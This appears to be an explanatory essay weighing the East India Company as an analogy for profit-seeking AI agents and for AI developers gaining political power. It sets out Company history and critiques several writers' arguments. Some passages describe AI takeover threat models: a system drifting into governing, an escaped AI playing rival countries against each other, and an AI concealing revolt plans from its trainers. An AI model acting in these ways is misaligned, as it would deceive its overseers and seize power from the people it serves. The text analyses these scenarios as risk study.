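# The East India Company as an analogy for profit-seeking AI that gains political power

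## What was the East India Company, and what is it being compared with?

The East India Company was an English, later British, trading corporation that existed from 1600 to 1874. London merchants founded it to buy spices in Asia, and for a century and a half it made its money mainly by shipping Asian goods to Europe. From the 1750s it also conquered and taxed territory in India, and by the mid-1850s it governed about two thirds of the subcontinent. Such a body is usually called a company-state, meaning a chartered corporation that also holds powers of government, such as making war, taxing and judging.

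Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite the Company because it is probably the best-known case of a business that became a government. Some compare it to an AI system instructed to make money, and others to the firms that build AI. These two comparisons are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

### Charter, monopoly and shares

A royal charter was a document in which a monarch granted a group of subjects rights and a legal existence. Elizabeth I granted the Company its charter on 31 December 1600. The *Charter of the East India Company* made the merchants "one body corporate and politick", so the Company was legally a single person that could own property and make contracts in its own name, whoever its members were.

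The charter also gave the Company a monopoly on all English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Straits of Magellan, according to the encyclopedia article *English East India Company (EIC)*. This area includes the whole of the Indian and Pacific Oceans. An English merchant who sailed there without the Company's licence risked prison and the loss of his ship and cargo, which would be split equally between the Crown and the Company. The monopoly did not bind the Dutch or the Portuguese, and in India the Company traded with the consent of local princes or of the Mughal emperors, who then ruled most of the country. The first grant ran for fifteen years, but a new charter made the Company permanent in 1609.

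The Company raised its money through a joint stock. Investors paid into a common fund, the Company traded with it as one firm, and each investor owned a share in proportion to his contribution, which he could sell. In the early decades, the Company wound up each fund after a set period and paid the investors out. Jennings, in *The East India Company's Transition*, dates the change to 1657, when an issue called the New General Stock gave the Company permanent capital. A shareholder who wanted his money back then had to find a buyer, because the Company kept the funds. Forts and garrisons are hard to maintain with money that must be returned to investors every few years, and Jennings considers the change important for the Company's later empire as well as for the history of the business corporation.

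### London, the trading posts and the army

By the eighteenth century the Company had several thousand shareholders, who met as the General Court. Later rules gave one vote for £1,000 of stock and two for £3,000. Most shareholders collected their dividends and took little interest in the Company's other affairs. Each year the shareholders elected twenty-four directors, who ran the Company from East India House in Leadenhall Street. Bowen (2009), in *People*, describes the directors and their clerks working through vast amounts of information and setting strategy for a business on the other side of the world.

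The Company called its salaried British employees in Asia its servants. They lived and worked in "factories", trading posts where merchants, or factors, bought goods and stored them between sailings. The first permanent factory in India opened at Surat, on the west coast, in 1613. By the middle of the eighteenth century the most important towns were Bombay, Madras and Calcutta, each the headquarters of a territorial unit called a presidency. The servants there bought Indian textiles, while others bought tea at Canton in China. British manufactures sold poorly in Asia, so the Company paid for much of this in silver. Few people in the Company wanted territory at that time.

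Each presidency had its own army. According to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, these began as a handful of guards at trading posts and started to grow in the 1740s, when British and French rivalry spread to India. The officers were British and a few regiments were wholly European, but the great majority of the soldiers were sepoys, Indians whom the Company attracted with good pay, pensions and grants of land. A 1767 return for the coast around Madras lists 2,502 Europeans and 15,490 sepoys. When needed, the Crown also lent regiments of the regular British Army, usually at the Company's expense. These "King's" or "Queen's" troops were a separate force, and the totals given below depend on whether a writer includes them.

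### The main events

Why trade turned into rule is a matter of dispute among historians. The order of events is not.

- **1600:** Elizabeth I grants the charter.
- **1757:** At Plassey, Company troops under Robert Clive defeat the ruler of Bengal, India's richest province.
- **1764:** At Buxar, about 7,000 Company troops defeat nearly 40,000 men fighting for the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II, and his allies.
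- **1765:** The emperor grants the Company the diwani, the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.
- **1773:** Parliament passes its first Act to regulate the Company's government in India.
- **1784:** A second Act places the directors under a board of ministers.
- **1813:** Parliament ends the monopoly of trade with India.
- **1833:** Parliament ends the Company's remaining trade and leaves it as an administrator.
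- **1857:** Sepoys of the Bengal army mutiny, and rebellion spreads across northern India.
- **1858:** Parliament transfers the government of India, and the armies, to the Crown.
- **1874:** The Company, by now an empty shell, ceases to exist under an Act of the year before.

The rising of 1857 was chiefly the work of the Company's Bengal army, and its other two armies, Madras and Bombay, did not follow. In *The Bengal Army and the outbreak of the Indian Mutiny*, David (2001) sets out to explain why most of the Bengal army's Indian soldiers mutinied.

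### How large it was

The diwani put the Company in charge of the taxes of about 20 million people. Ninety years later it governed two thirds of the subcontinent. The figures for its army in recent articles on AI need more care because they are undated. In ThePrint's column *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, puts the army at "some 260,000 men", about twice the size of Britain's own. Other accounts give "over 200,000".

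The encyclopedia article *Indian Army* gives the size of each presidency's army in 1763 and 1805, and the first two rows below show the combined totals. Holmes's *Sahib* puts the number of Indians in the Company's army in 1837 at under 200,000. The most complete count is for 1845 and comes from an 1856 gazetteer reproduced on The Victorian Web.

| Year | Who is in the count | Number |
|---|---|---|
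| 1763 | The three presidency armies | 18,230 |
| 1805 | The three presidency armies | 154,500 |
| 1837 | Indian soldiers of the Company only | under 200,000 |
| 1845 | All Company troops, Indian and European | 249,399 |
| 1845 | The same, with the Crown's regiments in India | 277,511 |
| 1857 | British and Indian troops, local contingents and military police | 350,538 |

A reasonable round number for the 1840s is 260,000, which is slightly high for the Company's own soldiers and slightly low if the Crown's regiments are included. "Over 200,000" is also safe for that decade. Neither figure fits 1805, and given the count for that year, the National Army Museum's date for an army of 250,000, "by the early 19th century", also seems too early.

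The date matters because a reader who sees the figure of 260,000 soldiers in a paragraph about the conquest of Bengal will picture the Company overrunning its neighbours with a huge army. When the Company fought at Buxar, it had fewer than 20,000 soldiers across all of India, about 7 per cent of the number in Mukunda's column. It built the much larger army after it had begun to collect taxes.

Very few of these people were British. Of the 249,399 soldiers in 1845, 13,715, or one in eighteen, were European. Holmes counts about 41,000 Europeans in all of India in 1837. Some 37,000 of them were soldiers, and only about 1,000 worked in the civil administration.

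The Company's finances show the same change from merchant to government. *Between Mars and Mammon*, Peers's study of the Company's armies between 1819 and 1835, takes its figures from a parliamentary inquiry of 1831–32. Between 1825 and 1830 the Company's direct trade with India lost between £150,000 and £500,000 a year, while its trade with China, which it did not rule, made a profit of about £1 million a year. In Bengal its income as a ruler came from land revenue, salt, customs and opium. Peers says he began his research because he was puzzled that a company governing India did not behave as he expected a commercial organisation to. The British state also had a stake in the Company's trade, because customs duties on its imports at one time supplied a tenth of the government's revenue.

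### The terms from AI

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself. For example, an agent told to raise a shop's profit might order stock, write to suppliers and change prices without asking a person to approve each move. A program that only answers a question about prices is not an agent in this sense. An AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

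An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. The shopkeeping program might deceive customers to raise profits, even though its owner never wanted it to, or it might come to pursue a larger budget for its own sake. A program that orders too much milk because it cannot forecast demand is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it still has the aim its owner intended.

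Economists have an older term for a related difficulty, the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it but cannot see everything the agent does, so the agent can serve its own interests. An economist's agent is usually a person and an AI agent is software, but the meanings overlap because an AI agent also normally acts on somebody's behalf.

The Company had this problem at every level. In 1771–72 a group of directors speculated improperly in the Company's own stock, which came to light only because a few well-informed shareholders kept asking questions in the General Court. The affair ruined the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke. Critics in Britain also accused the Company's servants in India of using its political and military power to make private fortunes. The most famous targets were Clive and Warren Hastings, both governors of Bengal,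 though Hastings was acquitted when Parliament tried him. Officials also departed from the directors' wishes for reasons other than greed. Lord Amherst went to govern India in the 1820s intending to carry out the directors' spending cuts. According to Peers, army officers and officials already there persuaded him that British rule might not survive unless he fought, and he went to war with Burma instead.

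### Two things the Company can stand for

In one version of the analogy, the Company stands for an AI system. People create an agent with a commercial aim, as the Crown and the investors did in 1600, and it gains power over territory and people that nobody planned to give it. The principals are the developer and the users, and the worry is that the system is misaligned, or that a seemingly harmless aim leads it to gather power anyway. The Company's servants and sepoys correspond to whatever the system acts through, such as human staff, machines or copies of itself. Evidence for or against this version has to come largely from the behaviour of AI systems.

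In the other version, the Company stands for an AI developer. This match is much closer on its face, since both are corporations with shareholders, managers and a government that can license or restrain them. Mukunda uses the Company this way in his column about AI executives whom heads of government treated as peers at a G7 summit, and about the money AI billionaires spent on a New York primary election. The political scientist Allison Stanger does too. Her essay *The AI Raj* compares the Company's trading posts and private armies with the data centres and algorithms of today's technology firms, and a notice from Harvard, the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025), summarises her claim as one about AI companies in particular. The evidence relevant to this version concerns firms' money, their government contracts, their lobbying and the laws that bind them.

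A single case can raise both worries. If a politically powerful developer handed much of its own work to AI agents, the agents would have roughly the role that the Company's servants had, and they could be misaligned. The two worries would still need different remedies. Making an AI system do exactly what its developer wants would fix the misalignment between them, but it would not limit the developer. It might even make the developer more powerful, since the Company's directors in London never had servants who fully obeyed them.

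## Who makes the comparison, and what do they use it to show?

Most people who compare AI to the Company do so in a paragraph or a single podcast remark, though a few have written whole essays on it. Four arguments recur. Two are about AI systems, which might gradually end up governing or might set rival human powers against each other. The other two are that AI developers are becoming company-states and that governments can still control them.

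### Drift into government

The drift argument appears in an online essay of January 2026. The essay lists thirteen ways in which a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could cause a catastrophe, and gives historical precedents for each. The Company gets one paragraph of four sentences, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The Company started with narrow commercial goals.
2. Through victories, alliances, subsidies and the right to tax, it came to run what was in practice a state, long before Britain formally ruled India.
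3. People will bring in AI systems as tools to improve logistics, trade or finance.
4. Those systems may come to manage the information, resources and means of enforcement that a society depends on.
5. So control over people's future could pass, without a coup, to whatever objective the systems are really pursuing.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. A system that manages a society's means of enforcement already has much of what makes a government, and the paragraph does not explain how a program that schedules ships would come to manage them. The Company's history is meant to supply that explanation. It does so only if commerce turned the Company from a trader into a ruler, which historians dispute.

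The essay's author acknowledges extensive help from AI in writing it. The paragraph cites no historian and shouldn't be treated as historical research, though that doesn't make its argument wrong. The catalogue lists the Company among the conquerors, with Cortés and Napoleon, as an example of an agent too capable for others to check. A trading firm that acquires an army and a tax base would fit better under the catalogue's next heading, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as money, security and control. The examples there are revolutionary movements, religious orders, bureaucracies and cancer cells. Instrumental convergence is also the reading of the Company that matters for an AI agent told to make money.

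### Playing one side against another

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's main worry, in the transcript on CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AI misalignment*, is "the AI playing us off each other", as the Company did with the provinces of India until it controlled the country. Some people hope for the reverse, that humans can keep AI systems in check by using them against each other. Patel made the remark in Torenberg, Smith and Patel (2025), *Dwarkesh and Noah Smith on AGI and the Economy*, a conversation that the investment firm a16z posted on 4 August 2025. The show Econ 102 released it again on 15 August as the a16z Podcast's *AGI Thought Experiment with Dwarkesh Patel, Noah Smith, and Erik Torenberg* (2025).

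Patel had made the comparison before, in June 2023, on his own Dwarkesh Podcast. His guest was Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, who had just described how a small band of Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire. Most of the fighters on the Spanish side were local people with grievances against the Aztecs, and the Spaniards later subjugated them too. Patel replied that India was a similar case, since the Company had allied with one kingdom against another and slowly expanded. He did not go further, but Shulman's side of the conversation supplies most of the missing steps:

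1. Indian states were rivals, and the Company grew by allying with some against others.
2. Today's great powers also distrust one another.
3. An AI system that had escaped its developer could offer a country behind in AI the technology to catch up, in exchange for workers, server farms and protection.
4. A government that refuses must worry that a rival will accept.
5. So human factions, each looking after itself, could do much of the work of putting AI in power.

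Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered with step 4, and added that the AI might negotiate better than any human politician and could back its offers with threats. He also thought an AI might need fewer allies than the conquistadors did, because it could make each ally much stronger. He cited the American invasions of Iraq, where better-aimed weapons led to losses he put at something like 100 to 1.

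Shulman did not expect such a plot to be easy. During training, developers rate a system's answers and adjust it towards the ones they prefer. A system planning a revolt would therefore have to keep giving its supervisors convincing plans for suppressing revolts, a difficulty no human conspiracy has faced. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

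### AI developers as company-states

Allison Stanger, the journalist Karen Hao and Gautam Mukunda all apply the comparison to firms. They share an outline:

1. The Company turned commercial success into one power of government after another.
2. AI developers now have money, infrastructure and political access on a scale that governments cannot ignore.
3. The public did not choose these firms and has little hold over them.
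4. So they could come to exercise powers of government without anyone having decided that they should.

They differ over how a profit-seeking firm gains political power. Stanger thinks it does so in the name of efficiency. The extract from her 2025 essay in (Roughly) Daily starts with the charter of 1600, which in her account only let the Company set up trading posts, negotiate with rulers and defend its commerce. By 1677 it could mint money on the Crown's behalf, and by 1765 it was collecting taxes. She believes technology firms are repeating this in months. Her chief example is the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk ran in 2025. Its staff got access to federal payment systems to look for waste, and within weeks they could reportedly alter government databases. She expects firms to gain further power through control of the information people see,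 infrastructure that its owners can use as a weapon, and cryptocurrencies that escape public control.

Musk's office is an awkward example because it was part of the government and its staff had the President's backing. That looks more like a royal grant than a slow, unnoticed encroachment. Stanger also says that few contemporaries noticed the Company's transformation because it was so gradual, but Parliament passed an Act to regulate the Company's rule in India eight years after the diwani.

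A year later, Stanger moved the comparison from government to knowledge. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) argues that AI firms are colonising what humanity has learned, and that their users resemble subjects because they cannot take their accumulated history with one system to a competitor. She proposes that people be able to move that history as they move a phone number. Local bodies such as public libraries would run their own small AI systems, operators would have to prove what their machines run without reading what users do, and only the most dangerous capabilities would require proof of identity. She estimates that the first 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years.

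Hao, who wrote the book *Empire of AI*, gives the state a much larger role. In *Decolonizing the Future*, her interview with Hendrix (2025), she says that trade that generally benefited both sides gave the Company economic and then political leverage in India, until it could do as it liked at other people's expense. She adds that the Crown fully backed the Company throughout and eventually gained by nationalising it. She sees the same bargain between the American government and Silicon Valley, each using the other to extend its reach. She also regards each AI developer as an empire of its own that justifies its growth by claiming to be morally better than its competitors. The notes to her interview on Keen On America liken OpenAI's stated aim of benefiting all humanity to the "civilizing mission" of colonial merchants.

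Much of Hao's evidence concerns what the firms take from poorer countries. Kenyan workers earned about $2 an hour reading horrific text so that OpenAI could build a filter. During a drought in Chile, residents fought a Google data centre that would have used more than a thousand times as much water as they typically did. These cases resemble the Company's treatment of India, but paying people badly or taking their water does not give a firm the power to tax or judge them. Hao also overstates how long the Company ruled the subcontinent. She says it was a couple of hundred years, but the Crown took over ninety-three years after the diwani.

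Mukunda considers the competition among the firms itself a reason to worry. In his Bloomberg column, which ThePrint republished, he argues that investors' valuations of AI developers make sense only if one of them ends up with a monopoly, and that such a firm might be the most powerful company in history. If none does, he says, the firms will fight both each other and the state for power. He adds that power, unlike wealth, is zero-sum, so if AI executives sit as equals with heads of government, the people those governments represent have less of it. This is consistent with Hao's account of company and Crown growing together, since the people who lost power in the eighteenth century were mostly Indians. Mukunda's main evidence is the New York primary on which AI billionaires spent more than $29 million. The winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, but Mukunda argues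 that every politician in America now knows the possible consequences of opposing the industry. This is plausible, though he could read almost any result the same way.

The comparison also appears in Indian business news. Business Today's *Bigger than nations* (2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software firm Zoho, has repeatedly invoked the Company, most recently after Google's parent company, Alphabet, borrowed $32 billion within 24 hours.

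### Governments can win

The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, is more hopeful, though only by a little. His essay appeared in the New York Times on 28 August 2026 and is also available as DT Next's *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*. Its argument is:

1. The Company was the most powerful corporation in history, and it had bought influence in the Parliament that was supposed to restrain it.
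2. Parliament nevertheless intervened several times from 1773, and took away the Company's remaining power after the rising of 1857.
3. Governments today still have the legal means to do the same, and China has recently used them.
4. So states can master corporations, if they have the nerve.

Much of the essay is about the harm the Company did to Britain. In 1693 it was using its own shares to buy influence with ministers and members of Parliament, and a later parliamentary inquiry found it guilty of bribery. In 1772, after a famine in Bengal and a collapse in its share price, it asked for a bailout. The government, which wanted only to keep the Company solvent, lent it £1.4 million and passed the Tea Act, which let it ship its unsold tea straight to America. Bostonians threw the tea into the harbour, and within three years Britain's American colonies had declared independence.

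Dalrymple sees the beginnings of the same thing in technology firms' lobbying and military work. In 2022, for instance, Musk declined to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea, reportedly frustrating a Ukrainian naval operation. The financial comparisons are weaker. Dalrymple compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's annual output, but market value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while output is one year's production.

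Dalrymple's figures for Parliament also need care. He says that about 40 per cent of MPs held Company stock, while Mukunda says that nearly a quarter held stock or drew Company pay in the 1770s. Neither gives a source. Dalrymple also says that one MP in twenty sat on the Company's board. The House of Commons then had 558 members, so that would be about twenty-eight MPs on a board of twenty-four.

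In the essay's recent cases, governments win against companies, but not always on the public's behalf. Chinese regulators cancelled the flotation of Ant Group, a financial firm worth over $310 billion, days after its co-founder Jack Ma criticised them. They later fined his other company, Alibaba, $2.75 billion. In the United States, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The President then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the firm a "supply chain risk". Dalrymple notes that Parliament in 1773 was trying to restrain a company's violence, whereas here the government was trying to remove restraints a company had set itself.

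The same doubt applies to the end of Company rule. Dalrymple sees it as a case of the state bringing a corporation under control, though he grants that Britain went on exploiting India much as before. Hao describes it as the state taking over an empire that a firm had built for it. Stanger would not leave control of AI firms to the government at all, because the American framework for reviewing new AI models is voluntary for the firms and secret from everyone else.

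Dalrymple and Stanger also disagree about what the Company was originally. Dalrymple says its charter authorised it from the beginning to found colonies and wage war. If so, the Company changed much less than Stanger's version suggests.

### Who plays which part

| Argument | The Company | Its servants and sepoys | The Indian states | Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | AI tools for trade, logistics or finance | Nobody | Societies that depend on the tools | Nobody |
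| Patel, with Shulman | AI systems acting for themselves | Human factions that ally with the AI | Rival countries | Nobody |
| Stanger | AI developers and other technology firms | Data centres and algorithms | Citizens and users who cannot leave | Congress, which is too slow, and then civil society |
| Hao | OpenAI and each of its competitors | Nobody | Poorer countries that supply labour, data and water | The American government, as a partner |
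| Mukunda | AI developers, especially a future monopolist | Nobody, though drones might replace the army | The public, as its share of power shrinks | Politicians who fear the industry's money |
| Dalrymple | Large technology firms | Lobbyists, and executives with army commissions | Ukraine, which depends on Starlink | Congress and the President |

Some of these counterparts are inferred, since few of the writers name one for every role. The Company's servants and sepoys are the hardest to match. This is a serious omission, because the Company could do very little without them. Dalrymple says its London headquarters had as few as thirty-five staff for much of the eighteenth century. Neither argument about AI systems includes a counterpart to Parliament, so neither can draw on how the Company lost its power.

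### Faster conquests and older warnings

Before the Company became a popular comparison, writers on AI risk were more interested in the conquistadors. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) discusses three men who seized territory for Spain or Portugal in the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire in about two years, starting with several hundred soldiers. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than two hundred, and Afonso de Albuquerque took several ports around the Indian Ocean. Shulman was probably thinking of this work when he credited the conquistador analogy to an employee of OpenAI, where Kokotajlo then worked.

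Patel mentions the conquistadors right after the Company, and both did rely on local allies, but the cases otherwise suggest different dangers. Cortés and Pizarro came to conquer, and they had largely succeeded before their victims understood what they were facing. The corresponding fear is that an AI system will suddenly be much more capable than its opponents, so any defence must already be in place. The Company traded in India for a century and a half before it ruled a province, and it took most of another century to dominate the subcontinent. An AI system that followed this course would gain power openly, through contracts and legal permissions. People would have many chances to stop it, but its next step would usually look harmless or profitable.

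In 2017, Common Dreams published an essay responding to Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's fears about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that turns the whole earth into a paperclip factory because making paperclips is its only goal. The essay argued that the business corporation already behaves like this. According to the essay, people created the corporation with good intentions in the seventeenth century, but its only goal is to make money for investors, and it has no interest in human welfare. The essay proposed rewriting corporate charters so that firms must also pursue social and environmental aims.

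The essay treats the corporation itself as the misaligned machine, so it loses the distinction between an AI system and the firm that builds it. Its history is also thin, since it says the first charters were simply meant to limit investors' losses and leaves out the monopoly in the Company's charter. It also assumes that a firm single-mindedly maximises profit, which fits the Company badly because its directors, servants and governors often wanted different things.

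### What one case can prove

Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that his case studies, though suggestive, did not "prove anything about AI". The Company's history doesn't prove anything about AI either, but a single case is still useful.

The Company's example can refute a claim that something never happens, such as the claim that a business cannot become a government because it only wants money. One clear example is also enough to establish Dalrymple's conclusion that states *can* master corporations.

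A historical case can also show how something might work. The Company's alliances show that divide and rule required local powers that feared each other more than the newcomer, a newcomer with something to sell them, and allies who could not get rid of it afterwards. Anyone applying this to AI can check for each condition. If one is missing, the argument needs a substitute from outside the Company's history.

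One case cannot show how likely such an outcome is, especially when people chose it for its ending. The Levant Company, another body of London merchants with a royal monopoly, traded with the Ottoman empire for more than two centuries without governing any of it, and it does not feature in essays about AI. If someone in 1600 had picked a trading company at random and it had gone on to rule two thirds of India, this would be some evidence that such companies often do. But writers on AI picked the East India Company because they already knew it had ruled India. To work out how often commerce leads to rule, a historian would have to count all the companies that had the opportunity, including those that only traded. Even then, the answer would be a rate for chartered companies in a world of sailing ships and weakening empires, and an estimate for AI would still need evidence about AI systems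 and the firms that make them.

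## Did the pursuit of profit make the Company a ruler?

The drift argument assumes that commerce pushed the Company into government. If the directors wanted an empire all along, or if their employees built one for reasons of their own, the Company is weak evidence about an agent that only wants to make money.

### From trade to taxes

The usual explanation has five steps:

1. Trade needs protection, because ships full of silver and cloth attract pirates, rival Europeans and local rulers.
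2. Protection means forts, and forts need soldiers.
3. Soldiers expect their pay even when a cargo sinks or sells badly, so the Company needs a steadier income than trade.
4. The steadiest income is a tax on land, and to collect it the Company must control territory.
5. Territory has neighbours, so it needs more soldiers, who need more taxes.

A merchant who cares only about profit has a reason to take each of these steps. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) explains the beginning by cost. A merchant in Asia could pay somebody else for protection or supply his own. The big companies supplied their own, which was cheaper and more reliable, and they could then use the same ships and guns to drive off competitors. An early governor-general of the Dutch East India Company thought that neither trade nor weapons could last without the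 other, because trade had to pay for the weapons that protected it.

The monopoly made forts worth paying for, because a fort protects every English ship in the harbour, and without a monopoly a merchant who has not paid towards it can undercut one who has. In 1682 the Company took Thomas Sandys to court for planning a voyage to Asia without its licence. Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, describes the trial. The Company argued that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts, soldiers and diplomacy that made trade with Asia possible. Sandys's side replied that such powers made the Company "a sort of republic for the management of trade". The court ruled for the Company but held that its authority came from the King.

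As early as 1689, the directors wrote to Bombay that raising tax revenue mattered as much as trade. Without it, they said, the Company was only a large number of interlopers with a royal charter, able to trade where nobody powerful cared to stop it. Two years later they cited the Dutch company as a model because it paid for its soldiers out of local taxes.

They could do little about it at the time. The Mughal emperor ruled about 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry. But by the 1750s his empire was breaking up, and Britain and France were fighting each other in India as well as in Europe. The nawab, or ruler, of Bengal attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta in 1756. Clive retook the town in January 1757 and won at Plassey in June. In 1765 he argued that the Company must "become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name" and bring its three European regiments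 up to a thousand men each. He thought this was the only way to secure its riches.

### What Bengal's taxes bought

Before the diwani, the Company shipped as much as £680,000 in silver from Europe in some years to pay for Indian goods. After 1765 it no longer sent silver to Bengal regularly, because it could buy goods there with Bengal's taxes. When the directors heard about the grant, they told their servants to increase purchases by all possible means. The Company spent about £500,000 of tax money on goods in 1766 and £700,000 a year or two later.

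However, the Committee of Secrecy's *Third Report* (1773), from a House of Commons inquiry, describes a system in which the Company bought goods only with the revenue left after other spending. Each presidency first paid for its own government and army, then sent some money to the other presidencies and to China. The committee also found military spending in the commercial accounts, where "Charges of Merchandize" included an average of £17,505 a year over the previous decade for raising recruits.

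Ten years later another group of MPs estimated what happened to Bengal's money:

| Use | Pounds a year |
|---|---|
| Tax collection, government and the army, in peacetime | at least 2,000,000 |
| Goods for England, 1777–80 | 1,000,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Support for Bombay | 160,000 |
| Money for the China trade | about 100,000 |

The Company paid for some of the goods in the second row with income from its monopolies inside Bengal and from selling European goods. Even so, the MPs estimated that goods worth at least £1 million left Bengal each year without payment. The Company was spending nearly twice as much on running and defending the province as on the goods it had come to buy.

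By one count, the Company had fewer than 20,000 soldiers in 1763. Clive, who had good reason to make his conquest sound impressive, told Parliament in 1769 that it had 50,000, and by 1805 it had about 150,000. Between 1767 and 1799 the Company fought Mysore four times, the Rohillas of northern India twice, and the Marathas and the French once each. Srivastava notes that its earlier wars had been about ports and commercial rights. In December 1780 Hastings warned the directors that he had already borrowed nearly £700,000 and that war might force him to stop buying goods altogether. By 1783 the Company had stopped using Bengal's revenue to buy goods.

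So good evidence supports the last step in the explanation. Once the Company taxed land, the cost of defending that land gave it a reason to seek more land. Phillips and Sharman describe both the English in India and the Dutch in Java as trapped in self-perpetuating militarism.

The evidence that trade leads a company to start collecting taxes is weaker. The best counterexample is the Company's own profitable business in China, where it bought tea for generations without ruling any of the country. Bengal's taxes helped pay for the tea, but the Company did not have to tax Canton to trade there. China's government could keep order in its ports and keep a foreign company's army out of them.

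### Was it ever just a trader?

According to the drift argument, the Company started out with narrow commercial goals. The historian Philip Stern doubts that its goals were ever that narrow. In *The Company-State*, Stern (2011) quotes Thomas Macaulay, a politician and Company employee, who in 1833 found it "strange, very strange" that a society of traders should run an empire. The traders seemed to him no better suited to the work than the Merchant Tailors' Company. Stern thinks their rule is much less strange if the Company had been a kind of government for most of its life.

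According to Peers's (2012) review of the book, the Company set up a town corporation at Madras in 1687, with a mayor and twelve aldermen. Its officials there decided who could carry an umbrella, a mark of rank. The Company also struck coins, put down a rebellion at Bombay and executed criminals on the Atlantic island of St Helena. By the late 1680s it was at war with both Siam and the nawab of Bengal. Peers concludes from this that Plassey was less of a break than most histories suggest.

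The charters also help settle the disagreement between Dalrymple and Stanger about what the Company was at first. According to Srivastava, the charter of 1600 let it make laws, punish offenders and wage war using the Crown's ships. It gained the right to raise its own forces in 1661 and control of Bombay in 1669. Dalrymple is closer to the truth, though the Company didn't gain full military powers until sixty years after it was founded.

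Stern's evidence damages any version of the drift argument in which nobody thought of governing until it happened, because the directors had already written to Bombay about it. But the motive they gave in that letter was commercial. They wanted revenue so that no local power could shut them out of a market. This is close to what instrumental convergence would predict, since the directors valued power as a means of protecting their trade. The scale was also different. A company that governs a few ports and an island has political experience and ambitions, but it is still far from taxing 20 million people.

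The Company's idea of itself also seems to have changed after it conquered Bengal. Srivastava went through the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. In the earlier records the Company treated its powers of government as a privilege granted by the Crown or Parliament. After Bengal it increasingly treated them as its own by right. When Parliament licensed a rival company in 1698, the directors complained of an attack on their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the 1770s they spoke only of rights. The subject came up more often around peace treaties, when the Company had to say what it was entitled to, and most often in 1773, when Parliament was trying to regulate it. A company under attack from Parliament would probably talk about its rights whatever it believed, so the count is imperfect evidence of a change of mind. If the change was real,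 it supports a different kind of drift, in which an organisation gains power for one reason and later comes to value keeping it for its own sake.

Historians remain divided over whether anyone planned the conquest. In the older account, the Company's men became "accidental and unwilling" sovereigns who reacted to one crisis after another. Srivastava and Stern both reject this, and they can point to directors who already wanted to settle Bombay as a colony in the 1670s. Other evidence supports the older account. The Act of 1784 forbade schemes of conquest, and the directors had told their servants to keep out of disputes between Indian powers. Hastings interfered in one at Delhi anyway, arguing that the Mughal emperor's authority was too short-lived to make him a power. Part of the disagreement may come from treating the Company as one mind, since its servants in Calcutta could deliberately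 pursue an expansion that nobody in London had planned.

### Whose profit?

If the people in Calcutta and London wanted different things, we need to specify whose profit we mean. Shareholders gained from Bengal at first, adding about £200,000 a year to their dividends after the diwani, while the government demanded £400,000 a year. Within a few years the Company could not keep up its payments to the government, and by 1772 it needed a rescue. Meanwhile its servants went on bringing home private fortunes.

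Adam Smith thought the trouble was built into the arrangement. Smith (1776), in *Book IV*, of *The Wealth of Nations*, compares what a ruler wants with what a merchant wants:

- A ruler who lives on a land tax does best when the country is productive. He should want as many buyers as possible for its goods, high prices for what it sells and low prices for what it imports.
- A merchant who buys in India to sell in Europe wants to pay as little as possible for Indian goods and charge as much as possible for European ones. He also wants to keep other buyers out.

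The Company was both merchant and ruler, so anything it did to help its trade tended to reduce its tax base. Adam Smith thought that a sensible owner of Bengal would have put taxes first, because they were large and permanent while a monopolist's profits were small and temporary. But the Company's merchants were unable to think like rulers, and treated government as an appendix to their business, useful for buying goods more cheaply. Smith had heard of the head of a trading post who ordered a peasant to plough up a field of poppies and sow grain. The official claimed to be preventing a food shortage, but he had opium to sell and wanted a higher price for it. At other times, when officials expected opium to be profitable, they had peasants' rice ploughed up to make room for poppies.

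Smith thought the interests of the Company's servants were worse for Bengal than those of their masters. The directors and shareholders at least owned something that would lose value if Bengal became poorer. A servant planned to make his money and go home, and the day after he left, it made no difference to him if an earthquake swallowed the country. Better information would not have changed this, because the servants knew what they were doing. Smith blamed their situation rather than their characters, and he doubted that their loudest critics would have behaved any better. *Adam Smith on the Wretched Spirit of Monopoly in the East Indies* argues that he was attacking the combination of economic and political power, not only monopoly.

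This makes the Company an awkward model for a profit-maximising AI. A firm that maximised its shareholders' long-run profit might have left Bengal alone, as the Company left China alone, or taxed it lightly and let everyone trade there. The conquest looks more like the work of an organisation whose employees could use its soldiers for their own benefit. An AI developer could have the same kind of principal-agent problem with its staff or its AI systems, whether or not anyone had told them to make money.

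Smith's argument does not rule out profit as the directors' motive. He shows that ruling Bengal as they did was bad for their business, but people often pursue profit and misjudge how to get it. The directors' first response to the diwani was to order more goods, and they took the gains from their servants' wars even when they disapproved of the wars. Profit was a motive at every level of the Company, though people at different levels sought different profits.

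### Companies that did not build empires

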